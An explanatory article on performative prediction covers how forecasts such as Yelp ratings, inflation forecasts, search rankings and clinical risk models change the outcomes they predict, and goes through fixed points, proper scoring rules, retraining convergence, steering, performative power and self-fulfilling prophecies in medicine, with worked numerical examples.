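# Designing incentives when predictions change the behaviour of the people they score

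## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

A performative prediction is a prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. Credit scores, school risk scores, election polls and inflation forecasts can all have this effect, because people act on them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges the applicant a higher interest rate, and the extra cost causes the default. "Performative prediction" is also the name of a young branch of machine learning that studies such predictions.

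The designer, meaning whoever chooses the scoring rule, the training objective or the payment, has two sets of incentives to consider. The people being scored, whose traits or future behaviour are predicted, may respond to the prediction or to the rule that produced it. The forecaster, whether a person or a model, responds to the reward for accuracy.

Restaurant ratings offer an unusually clean way to measure how much a published number affects behaviour. The review site Yelp rounds each restaurant's average rating to the nearest half-star, so an average of 3.74 appears as 3.5 stars and an average of 3.76 as 4, although reviewers rated the two restaurants almost identically. In *Learning from the Crowd*, Anderson and Magruder (2012) used this rounding as a natural experiment, with a regression discontinuity design that compares restaurants just below a cutoff with those just above it. If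 nothing else changes at the cutoff, any jump in reservations there comes from the displayed stars. They found that an extra half-star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often, a rise of 49 percent.

Yang (2012), in *Economists find Yelp significant to restaurants*, reports on data from 328 restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area and 148,000 reviews. Going from 3 to 3.5 stars raised the chance of selling out at peak times from 13 to 34 percent, and going from 3.5 to 4 added another 19 percentage points. Restaurants already listed in well-known guides showed no significant effect, which Magruder explained by saying that diners knew them anyway. The working paper *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* uses the same rounding and estimates that a full extra star raises revenue by 5 to 9 percent, with no effect on chain restaurants.

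Anderson and Magruder's comparison assumes that nothing else changes at the cutoff. Owners who could nudge their average rating over a cutoff would differ from those just below it in effort as well as in stars. Anderson and Magruder ran several checks and found no manipulation that would invalidate their comparison. Hunter, a marketing researcher at Boston College, does find ratings bunched around rounding thresholds, and takes this as a sign that firms work to get past them and stay there. Such bunching complicates the statistics, but it is also direct evidence that a published rule changes behaviour.

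A Yelp star rating is roughly a forecast of how much the next diner will like the meal, but the study measured how full restaurants were. It therefore shows that diners react strongly to ratings, but not whether a crowded dining room makes the meal better or worse and so affects the rating.

### How the influence travels

Yelp ratings influence where diners book by changing what they believe about a restaurant, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. Polls that persuade voters to abandon a candidate also work by changing beliefs.

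A forecast can also change the outcome by influencing someone's decision, even if the people being scored never see it. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) contrasts weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather, with the inflation forecasts of central bank staff. Policymakers rely partly on those forecasts to set interest rates, which then affect inflation. In the paper's model, the outcome is the sum of the underlying state of the economy, the policy action and random noise, and the action depends on the forecast. Fybish and Susnjak give two examples from hospitals. When a model flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge, the flag can trigger follow-up care that prevents the return. Doctors may also withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient then dies.

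The last channel is the rule itself. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who knows that high-risk patients get extra care and therefore exaggerates symptoms in the discharge interview. The patient only needs to know roughly how the model works, so the behaviour changes before the model has issued any prediction about them. Shah and Steinhardt's course notes on forecasting, *Predictions Affecting Outcomes*, also separate the information a prediction carries from the incentives it creates. The distinction matters in practice because a hospital that hides its risk scores from patients closes the belief channel but leaves the other two open.

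Whatever the channel, a prediction can push the outcome in either direction, and it is called self-fulfilling if it makes itself correct or self-defeating if it makes itself wrong. The first term comes from sociology. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank that fails in 1932 because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Predictions about Halley's comet, Merton noted, do not affect its orbit. His definition was narrower than the modern one because it required the belief to be false at the start. He also warned that a track record can mislead, since the person who spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof of having been right all along.

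Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions because they believed Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left those workers with few jobs except those employers offered during strikes, so the "facts" kept confirming the belief. To show that exclusion led to the strikebreaking, Merton pointed out that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had since admitted Black workers. An accuracy record alone cannot provide such evidence, because it doesn't show what happens where the prediction no longer governs the decision.

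### Can a public forecast be correct?

Another of Merton's examples is a student who is convinced of failing, worries instead of studying, and fails. A numerical version makes the logic exact. Suppose that a tool announces a student's chance p of passing a course. A hopeful figure encourages the student and a bleak one discourages, so that after the announcement the true chance becomes

r(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

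The reaction function r maps an announced prediction to the true probability of the outcome once the announcement is out. If the tool announces 0.2, the true chance is 0.4. If it announces 0.9, the true chance is 0.75. Both forecasts are wrong. A forecast p is still correct after the tool announces it only if r(p) = p, which here means p = 0.3 + 0.5p, or p = 0.6. This value is called the fixed point.

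A forecast of 0.6 can be correct in this sense even if the student would have had a different chance without an announcement. Suppose a teacher privately and correctly puts the chance without an announcement at 0.7. If the teacher announces 0.7, the true chance becomes 0.65 and the forecast is false. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may.

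They were answering an old doubt. Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, wrote a book in 1928 arguing that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. Friedman (2014) recounts in *Fortune Tellers* that Morgenstern believed any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each endlessly trying to guess what the other will guess.

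Grunberg and Modigliani studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers respond to price forecasts. In the same year, Herbert Simon studied election polls that draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. Both papers concluded that a correct public prediction exists as long as the outcome is bounded and the reaction is continuous. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates the argument with a graph of the resulting probability, r(p), against the announced prediction, p. The forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal r(p) = p. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at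 once.

The argument holds whether the reaction helps or hurts the forecast. Suppose the school sends more tutors when the announced figure is lower, so that r(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. Announcing 0.2 is now self-defeating because it produces a true chance of 0.8, but 0.6 is again a fixed point. Looking back in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) made the general point that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative.

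This result depends on continuity, however, and many real decisions have cutoffs. Suppose the school tutors only the students whose announced chance of passing is below 0.5, and that tutored students pass with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.4. Any announcement below 0.5 then makes the true probability 0.8, and any announcement of 0.5 or more makes it 0.4. The reaction curve jumps over the diagonal, so no single number is correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a Covid-19 example. If the forecast probability of high cases is above one half, policymakers impose social distancing and cases stay low. If it is lower, they leave policy unchanged and cases soar. Simon's elections are less prone to this problem because thousands of voters, each switching at a slightly different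 poll figure, together produce something close to a smooth curve.

A forecaster facing a jump can still randomise. In the tutoring example, the tool could announce 0.499 to a random quarter of students, who would pass at a rate of 0.8, and 0.501 to the rest, who would pass at a rate of 0.4. The average forecast would be about 0.5 and the average pass rate would be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, so the forecasts would be right on average. More generally, Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that learning algorithms can efficiently find randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average, including within many subgroups, however abruptly people react. Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can pass very demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the tutoring example, every student would get a forecast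 of about 0.5, even though one group would pass at twice the rate of the other.

More than one forecast can also be correct. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) describes a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. A forecast of 0.1 comes true because it scares investors off, while 0.9 comes true because it attracts money and effort. A forecast of 0.8 would also come true, though only precariously. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.1, but the founder would much rather have 0.9, because the choice of forecast determines her chance of success.

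So Morgenstern was wrong that correct public forecasts are impossible, but his pessimism is more justified in practice. Palacio-Vera (2023) stresses in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction function to compute the fixed point. That includes how far suppliers will believe the forecast, and each degree of belief has its own fixed point. Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes this requirement when enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they think will be busy. When nearly everybody follows the crowd, as in a bank run, the forecaster's credibility determines the outcome. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless the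 forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Machine-learning practitioners mostly avoid having to know the reaction function by retraining models on fresh data, which sometimes leads to a fixed point.

### Paying for honest forecasts

Even when a correct forecast exists and the forecaster knows it, the forecaster may prefer to report something else. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, addresses this kind of problem. It starts with the result a designer wants and works out rules that will lead self-interested people to produce it, even though they know things the designer does not. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each participant does best by being honest. A standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders cannot lower the price they would pay by bidding less, so they may as well bid what the item is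 worth to them.

For forecasts, the mechanism is a scoring rule, which fixes in advance how a payment depends on the forecast and the outcome. Plausible rules can fail badly by rewarding forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a school fines the forecaster by the distance between the forecast and the outcome, coded 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A forecaster who believes the chance of a pass is 0.6 expects a fine of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 for reporting 1, and so will claim to be certain of a pass.

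Squaring the distance repairs this. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1; lower is better, and its negative serves as a payment. Let q be the probability the forecaster believes and p the one reported. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain p, so the forecaster does best by setting p = q. With q = 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.33 for a report of 0.9. A payment that makes honest reporting optimal when the forecast cannot affect the outcome is called a proper scoring rule.

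The theory has assumed almost from the beginning that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts. Boeken and colleagues point to a 1956 paper by McCarthy that lists, among its assumptions, that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Most later work has kept this assumption without mentioning it. Without it, q becomes r(p), a function of the report. The term q(1 − q), which measures how uncertain the outcome is, then also depends on the report, so the two-line proof no longer works.

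Performative prediction therefore leaves the designer with two incentive problems. First, the people being scored have a reason to adapt to the rule. A student who learns that the tool counts library visits can swipe in and leave, or stay and study, and the entry log looks the same either way. Second, the forecaster has a reason to influence the outcomes being predicted. In 2003 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, proposed a market for bets on political events, and one of its sample questions was the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Shah and Steinhardt use this example to show how a trader could profit by causing the event. They doubt that such a thin market would have paid enough to tempt anyone, but public outcry ended the project. A forecaster who informs a school can influence outcomes just by choosing what to announce. Under the Brier score,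 forecasters can expect the best scores on near-certain outcomes, so they gain as much from a student who is sure to fail as from one who is sure to pass.

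## What does a model learn from data that it has itself changed?

The people who maintain a model usually notice performativity as a rise in error some months after deployment, and they respond by retraining the model on fresh data. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish drift that the model causes from drift that would happen without it. An ageing population changes a hospital's patients whether or not the hospital uses a model. A readmission model changes the data itself, because the follow-up care it triggers makes patients less likely to return than earlier patients with the same records. Lending models can also leave gaps in the data, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Retraining does not end the problem, because the retrained model changes the data again.

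Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) put this loop into mathematical form in the paper that founded the field, also titled *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average loss, or prediction error, on one fixed distribution of data. They replaced that distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. For each model, the map gives the data that would result from deploying it. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on its own data:

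PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that results from deploying it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that results from its own deployment, so that retraining on that data would return the same model. These two conditions are equivalent if the model does not affect the data, but if it does, a model can meet either one without meeting the other.

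In the student example, the model is a single number p, announced to a large class of identical students, and a fraction r(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p of them pass. The stable model is the fixed point p = 0.6, where the fraction who pass equals the number announced. For realistic models, stability is a weaker property than correctness. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that Grunberg and Modigliani assumed a forecaster who could predict perfectly in private, whereas a machine-learning model may be too simple to fit everyone. A stable straight-line model is the best straight line for the data that results from its use, but it may still be wrong about many individuals.

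### When retraining settles down

Suppose the school starts with a tool that announces 0 to the whole class. Then 30 percent pass, so the retrained tool announces 0.3. That announcement leads 45 percent to pass, and the next announcements are 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625. Each round halves the distance to 0.6 because the reaction function has a slope of 0.5, so any change in the announcement changes the pass rate by half as much.

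The general version of this result depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure that movement with the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if both were piles of sand. The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. If γ is large, the loss forms a steep bowl with a clear lowest point. The smoothness constant, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point changes by one unit. They prove that if

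ε < γ/β,

retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

If two deployed models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. Smoothness limits the resulting change in the slope of the loss to βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, this change moves its lowest point by at most βεd/γ, so the two retrained models differ by no more than that. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, so retraining converges to the same model from every starting point.

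For the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, so the threshold is 1. The sensitivity of the class is the slope of its reaction function, 0.5, so the theorem predicts exactly the halving seen above. The theorem doesn't cover Heitzig's founder, for whom forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all come true. A continuous reaction curve that crosses the diagonal at all three points must be steeper than the diagonal somewhere, which puts its sensitivity above 1. If investors always respond better to a higher forecast, retraining from just below 0.8 leads down to 0.1, and retraining from just above it leads up to 0.9.

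Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. The plain distance between forecast and outcome, the fine that rewarded false certainty in the previous section, is a loss without curvature. Suppose a school trains its tool on that loss in the earlier case where lower forecasts bring more tutors and the pass rate is r(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. The best-fitting forecast is 1 whenever more than half the class passes and 0 whenever less than half does. After an announcement of 0, 90 percent pass, so the tool announces 1. Then 40 percent pass, so it announces 0 again, and the cycle never ends. If the school squares the distance instead, the same class produces announcements of 0.9, 0.45, 0.675 and 0.5625, which approach 0.6. A sharp cutoff breaks the sensitivity condition and can also cause a cycle. If only students with a forecast below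 0.5 get a tutor, retraining alternates between 0.8 and 0.4.

Strong convexity also rules out neural networks, whose loss can have many local minima. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by assuming that people react to a model's predictions and not to its parameters. Two networks with different parameters but identical outputs then produce the same data, and retraining can converge even though the loss is not convex in the parameters. The assumption is also more realistic, since few borrowers see the parameters of a bank's model. A related loop arises when generative models train on text or images that earlier models produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof that this retraining also converges if the amount of generated material in the new training data is small enough.

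The simplest form of retraining also discards the data from earlier deployments. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that reusing this data can speed up convergence and extend it to more problems. Suppose a class's pass rate is r(p) = 1 − p when its school announces a prediction of p. If the school starts at 0.2 and retrains only on the latest result, its predictions alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. A school that pools all its results would see pass rates of 0.8 and 0.2, announce their average of 0.5, and find that exactly half the class passes.

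Even when retraining does converge, it may not reach the model with the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between any stable model and any optimal one by

2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point changes by one unit. Weak reactions and a strongly curved loss therefore keep the two close together. In the student example L is 1, ε is 0.5 and γ is 2, so the bound is 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that leaves plenty of room for the optimal announcement to differ from the correct one.

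### Learning and steering

The actual difference is 0.4. Substituting r(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p into the expected Brier score gives

(p − r(p))² + r(p)(1 − r(p)) = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The p² terms cancel, and the loss falls steadily as the announcement rises. The optimal announcement is therefore 1.0, which raises the pass rate to 0.8 and has a loss of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the correct forecast of 0.6.

A weaker group might have r(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. These students respond to encouragement just as strongly but start from a lower base. Their fixed point is 0.4. The expected loss from announcing p is 0.2 + 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 0, but announcing 0 cuts their pass rate to 0.2.

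| Group | Announcement | Pass rate | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.6 (stable) | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Stronger | 1.0 (optimal) | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Weaker | 0.4 (stable) | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Weaker | 0.0 (optimal) | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Both optimal announcements are wrong by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the loss. But they also make the outcome more certain, which reduces r(1 − r) by 0.08, from 0.24 to 0.16. The same objective raises one group's pass rate and lowers the other's because it contains no term for whether students pass. With a slope of 0.5, minimising the loss raises the pass rate of any group whose fixed point is above one half and lowers it for any group whose fixed point is below.

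This steering works only if the tool can tell the groups apart. If the two groups are equally large and the tool must announce the same figure to both, the average loss is 0.25 whatever that figure is, so steering people cannot reduce it.

Perdomo and colleagues give a milder example in which a single model serves two groups, one with a feature x = +1 and the other with x = −1. The model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θx, and the true probability is 0.5 + μx + εθx. If predictions had no effect, the best θ would be μ. The stable value is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, these three values of θ produce forecasts of 0.60, 0.63 and 0.70 for the group with x = +1, and 0.40, 0.37 and 0.30 for the other group. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups, and people's reactions to the predictions make part of the exaggeration true.

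There are thus two ways to lower performative risk. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the replacement's loss on today's data, and lowering it is ordinary learning. The term in brackets is the change in loss caused by shifting the data, and lowering it is steering. In the stronger group, moving the prediction from 0.6 to 1.0 looks like a mistake on today's data, because it would raise the loss from 0.24 to 0.40. The change in the students' behaviour then lowers the loss by 0.20, to 0.20.

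Retraining on past data can learn from people's behaviour but not steer it, because it treats the data as given. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) calls this ex-ante optimisation. Ex-post optimisation instead chooses a model by its loss after deployment, for example through randomised trials of competing versions. This can steer behaviour even if nobody intends it to. A school that tries a prediction of 0.6 in some classes and 1.0 in others, then keeps the version with the lower measured error, will choose 1.0. In the weaker group, the same procedure will choose 0.

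Avoiding such trials can leave a better announcement undiscovered. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data these models produce never contradict them. A school that always announces 0.4 to the weaker group sees 40 percent of that group pass every year. Its records appear to measure the students' ability, but they contain no evidence that announcing 1.0 would raise the pass rate to 0.7.

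### What it takes to find an optimum

A designer can easily check whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting data, retraining, and seeing whether the model changes. Confirming that a model is optimal is much harder. The designer has to compare every candidate model on the data that it would itself produce, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. The practical methods differ mainly in how much they assume about people's reactions.

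Local search requires the fewest assumptions. The designer deploys slightly different versions, measures the loss of each, and moves in whichever direction lowers it. This works if the performative risk has a single local minimum, which even the conditions of the convergence theorem do not guarantee. Suppose a class has a pass rate of r(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p when the school announces p. The slope is below 1, so retraining converges, here to 0.67. But the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.3p − 0.4p², which peaks at 0.375 and falls on either side. A school that starts at 0.3 and keeps moving to lower the loss ends up announcing 0, with a loss of 0.20 and a pass rate of 20 percent, while one that starts at 0.5 ends up announcing 1, with a loss of 0.10 and a pass rate of 90 percent.

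A more thorough search also has to consider models far from the current one, but knowing a limit on people's sensitivity reduces the number it has to try. After each deployment, the designer can calculate how any other model would have scored on the observed outcomes, but doesn't know how far that model would shift them. Suppose the school announces 0.6 to the original, stronger group and knows that the sensitivity is at most 0.5. On current data, announcing 0 would have a loss of 0.60. The change could lower the pass rate by at most 0.3, which would reduce the loss to 0.30. That is still worse than the present 0.24, so the school can rule out 0 without trying it. Announcing 1 would have a loss of 0.40 on current data, but the shift could reduce that to 0.20, so the school has to try it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm built on this idea. Its guarantees weaken quickly as the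 number of parameters grows, which makes it a poor fit for large models.

The designer can also fit a model of people's reactions and use it to calculate the best predictor. If the school knows that the reaction is a straight line, two deployments are enough. Announcements of 0.2 and 0.9 produce pass rates of 0.4 and 0.75, which give the line 0.3 + 0.5p. With real data, the model can be wrong because the sample is small or because the model has the wrong shape, and more data fixes only the first problem. If the school instead has the tutoring cutoff at 0.5, the same two announcements produce pass rates of 0.8 and 0.4. A straight line through those points implies that a forecast of 0.58 would be correct, but only 40 percent would pass. Even so, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that an imperfect model of reactions can beat assumption-free search when data are scarce. The designer can also hedge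 by choosing the predictor that does best in the worst case across a range of plausible reactions, as Kehrenberg and colleagues describe.

Fitting such a model requires data in which similar people received different forecasts. If a tool always gives high forecasts to students with good attendance, you can't tell from their results whether the attendance or the forecast helped. The first step is to record every forecast alongside the outcome. To separate the two effects, the designer then has to randomise some of the forecasts, which means running an experiment on the people being scored.

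Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a distribution map, which describes how the data change with the model deployed, from real deployments. Each deployment shows how people react to only one model, and observing their reactions to many would be expensive and sometimes unethical. Borrowers may also take years to adapt to a new lending rule, while the basic theory assumes that the data have settled before the next round begins. Most researchers therefore take a real dataset, such as credit records, and add a reaction of their own design. Convergence in these tests confirms the mathematics but is only weak evidence that real borrowers react mildly enough for the theorem to apply.

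Recent theory still mostly aims for stability. In *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a model trained jointly by many separate data holders, each with a population that reacts in its own way. They define the optimal model but look for the stable one, because finding the optimum would require estimating how every population responds to the shared model. Their convergence guarantee again requires reactions to be weak enough.

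### Power and competition

A tool can steer a class only as far as the students respond to it. Hardt and colleagues turn this observation into a measure of a firm's influence. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by any action open to it:

P = max over actions f of the average, over people u, of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

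Here z(u) is person u's current data, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f. The investigator chooses the population, the actions and the distance. Suppose the school now announces 0.6 and the outcome of interest is the pass rate. The school's performative power is then 0.3, because the biggest change it could make is to lower the pass rate from 0.6 to 0.3 by announcing 0.

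They prove that steering can improve on ordinary learning by at most 4LP, with L as before. This bound can be very loose. For the class it is 1.2, which is more than the highest possible Brier loss, while the gain from steering is only 0.04. The bound is most informative when the firm's power, P, is close to zero, because it then shows that the firm can do little better than learn from the data it has. Economists make the same distinction between a small seller, who must take the market price as given, and a monopolist, who can set it.

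Competition reduces power partly by dividing the audience. Suppose several tools serve the stronger group, each student reads one of them at random, and the school scores every tool on all the students. A single tool would announce 1.0. With two tools, each is still penalised in full for exaggerating but moves only half the students, and in equilibrium both announce 0.7. With ten tools, the figure is 0.61. As the number of tools grows, the announced figure approaches the stable forecast of 0.6, in line with a general result that Hardt and colleagues prove for identical firms. If one owner had all ten tools, or their owners colluded, every tool would announce 1.0 again.

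Competition also lets people go elsewhere. In another of their models, two firms offer the same service and accept applicants who score above a threshold. Applicants choose whichever firm is easier to satisfy, so the firms undercut each other until both have the lowest threshold they can sustain. Neither firm can then make applicants change anything, so performative power is zero even with only two competitors. This result requires the services to be perfect substitutes and applicants to switch freely. When a service has no close substitute, people will put up with more to keep using it, which gives the firm more power. A firm also has more power if it can personalise decisions, because it can push each person as far as that person is willing to go.

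Less steering can leave some of the people being scored worse off. Competition would raise the weaker group's forecast from 0 back to about 0.4 and double its pass rate, but it would also undo the stronger group's gain. Predictions would still influence outcomes, because students react to what they read however many tools there are. With many tools, though, no single one can profit from changing what students read.

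### Measuring power in a search engine

The definition is practical because an investigator can measure the effect of one action without knowing the whole reaction function. Power is the maximum effect over all actions, so the effect of any one action is a lower bound on it. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used this approach to study search engines, which in effect predict which result a user will want and display it first. Its case study was the European Commission's action against Google, which the Commission fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping comparison service. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

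The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly either left the page alone or made one of six changes, which swapped two of the first three ordinary results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or did both. The setup took about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice, and repeating a search brought up the same arrangement. The researchers recorded the position of each click but not the search terms. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning.

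Moving Google's first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 percent, a 44 percent loss of traffic. Moving it down two places reduced its traffic by more than half. The Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in the UK. On pages that normally carried a shopping box, a one-place drop combined with advertisements and boxes reduced the first result's clicks by 66 percent, compared with a page that had neither.

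Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks, so each arrangement was nearly performatively stable. An engineer who judged any of these rankings by its own clicks would conclude that the top result deserved its place. Google's original order was still informative, since its first choice attracted more clicks in the top position than its second or third choice did when moved there. But a randomised comparison was needed to separate a result's quality from the effect of showing it first.

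Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use a hypothetical example to connect the measurements with the shopping case. Suppose a shopping site gets 80 percent of its referrals from Google, and 70 percent of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. Suppose also that rearranging the page diverts 66 percent of clicks from the first position, and that the average across the top two positions is a fifth lower. Google could then redirect about 30 percent of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66).

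The randomisation makes the effect on these participants' clicks convincing, but the team recruited them through personal contacts, and other users may behave differently. Only about 600 searches were on Bing, where the effect looked even larger but was much less certain. The extension made small changes to individual searches, whereas a search engine that kept demoting good results might eventually drive users away. The Commission's own experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because it made the results noticeably worse. The team's experiment measures how much a ranking can change what people click on, but not whether they found what they were looking for.

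## Can a prediction be accurate and still fail the people it scores?

Hospitals and schools usually judge a predictive model by its accuracy, but they adopt it to help patients and students. Accuracy can be a poor measure of that help in three ways. A forecast of harm can be right because it caused the harm, or it can be right and change nothing. It can also look wrong because somebody acted on it in time to prevent the harm.

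### Forecasts that cause the harm they predict

Doctors sometimes withdraw life support because they expect a comatose patient to do badly. Most ethical discussion of this practice concerns patients who might have lived, but Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, focus on the damage to medical knowledge. The death matches the forecast whether or not the patient would otherwise have recovered, so the records don't show which forecasts were mistaken. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that some forecasts change only how an outcome comes about, as when a patient who would have died anyway dies after doctors stop treatment. Doctors cannot tell afterwards which patients these were, so they learn little from any of the deaths.

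The same thing can happen to a whole category of patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to allocate ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent, which rules out people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, their survival may get worse, and nobody will notice if the technology later improves enough to help them.

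*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when a model can do this kind of harm and still pass the usual checks. In the paper's main example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, so patients who have them get low predictions and lose the treatment. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating exactly the patients it was helping.

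Suppose 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of another 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with radiotherapy and 30 without it. A model trained on data from a period when everyone received radiotherapy predicts a survival probability of 0.7 for the slow group and 0.5 for the fast group. If the hospital then treats only patients with a prediction above 0.6, the fast group goes untreated and 20 more of them die within six months.

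Medical researchers most often check a model's discrimination, or how well it ranks patients. The standard measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of patients who died who had fast ones. It is (70/120 + 50/80)/2, or about 0.60, before deployment and (70/100 + 70/100)/2, or 0.70, afterwards.

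| | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Model decides | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Model decides, after retraining | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

The ranking improves because the patients with the worse prognosis now do even worse. The Brier score does not change at first, because the greater certainty that patients in the fast group will die exactly offsets the error in the group's forecast.

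Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version for a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the hospital used to treat either everybody or nobody. It now treats a group x only if the model's prediction f(x) is above a threshold λ, and only one group is above it. If the hospital reserves treatment for patients with good predicted outcomes, and the treatment hurts neither group, then the AUC cannot fall after deployment, however well or badly the model ranked patients beforehand. Whether deployment harms anyone depends on earlier practice. If everybody used to get a helpful treatment, the group below the threshold loses it. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, harmful deployments sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

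Calibration is a better alarm. A model is calibrated if its forecasts match observed frequencies, so that 70 percent of patients with a prediction of 0.7 survive. In the example, the fast group has a prediction of 0.5 but only 30 percent survive, so a calibration check would reveal that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has had no effect on outcomes. The reason is that, for each group,

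change in survival = (change in treatment) × (effect of treatment).

If the same forecast is correct before and after, the left side is zero, so either the group's treatment stayed the same or it makes no difference to that group.

However, the alarm soon stops if the hospital follows the common advice to retrain the model when its calibration slips. The retrained model predicts 0.3 for the fast group, which is now correct. It is calibrated and has a better Brier score than the original had. It is also performatively stable, because the hospital will keep refusing to treat these patients and 30 percent of them will still survive.

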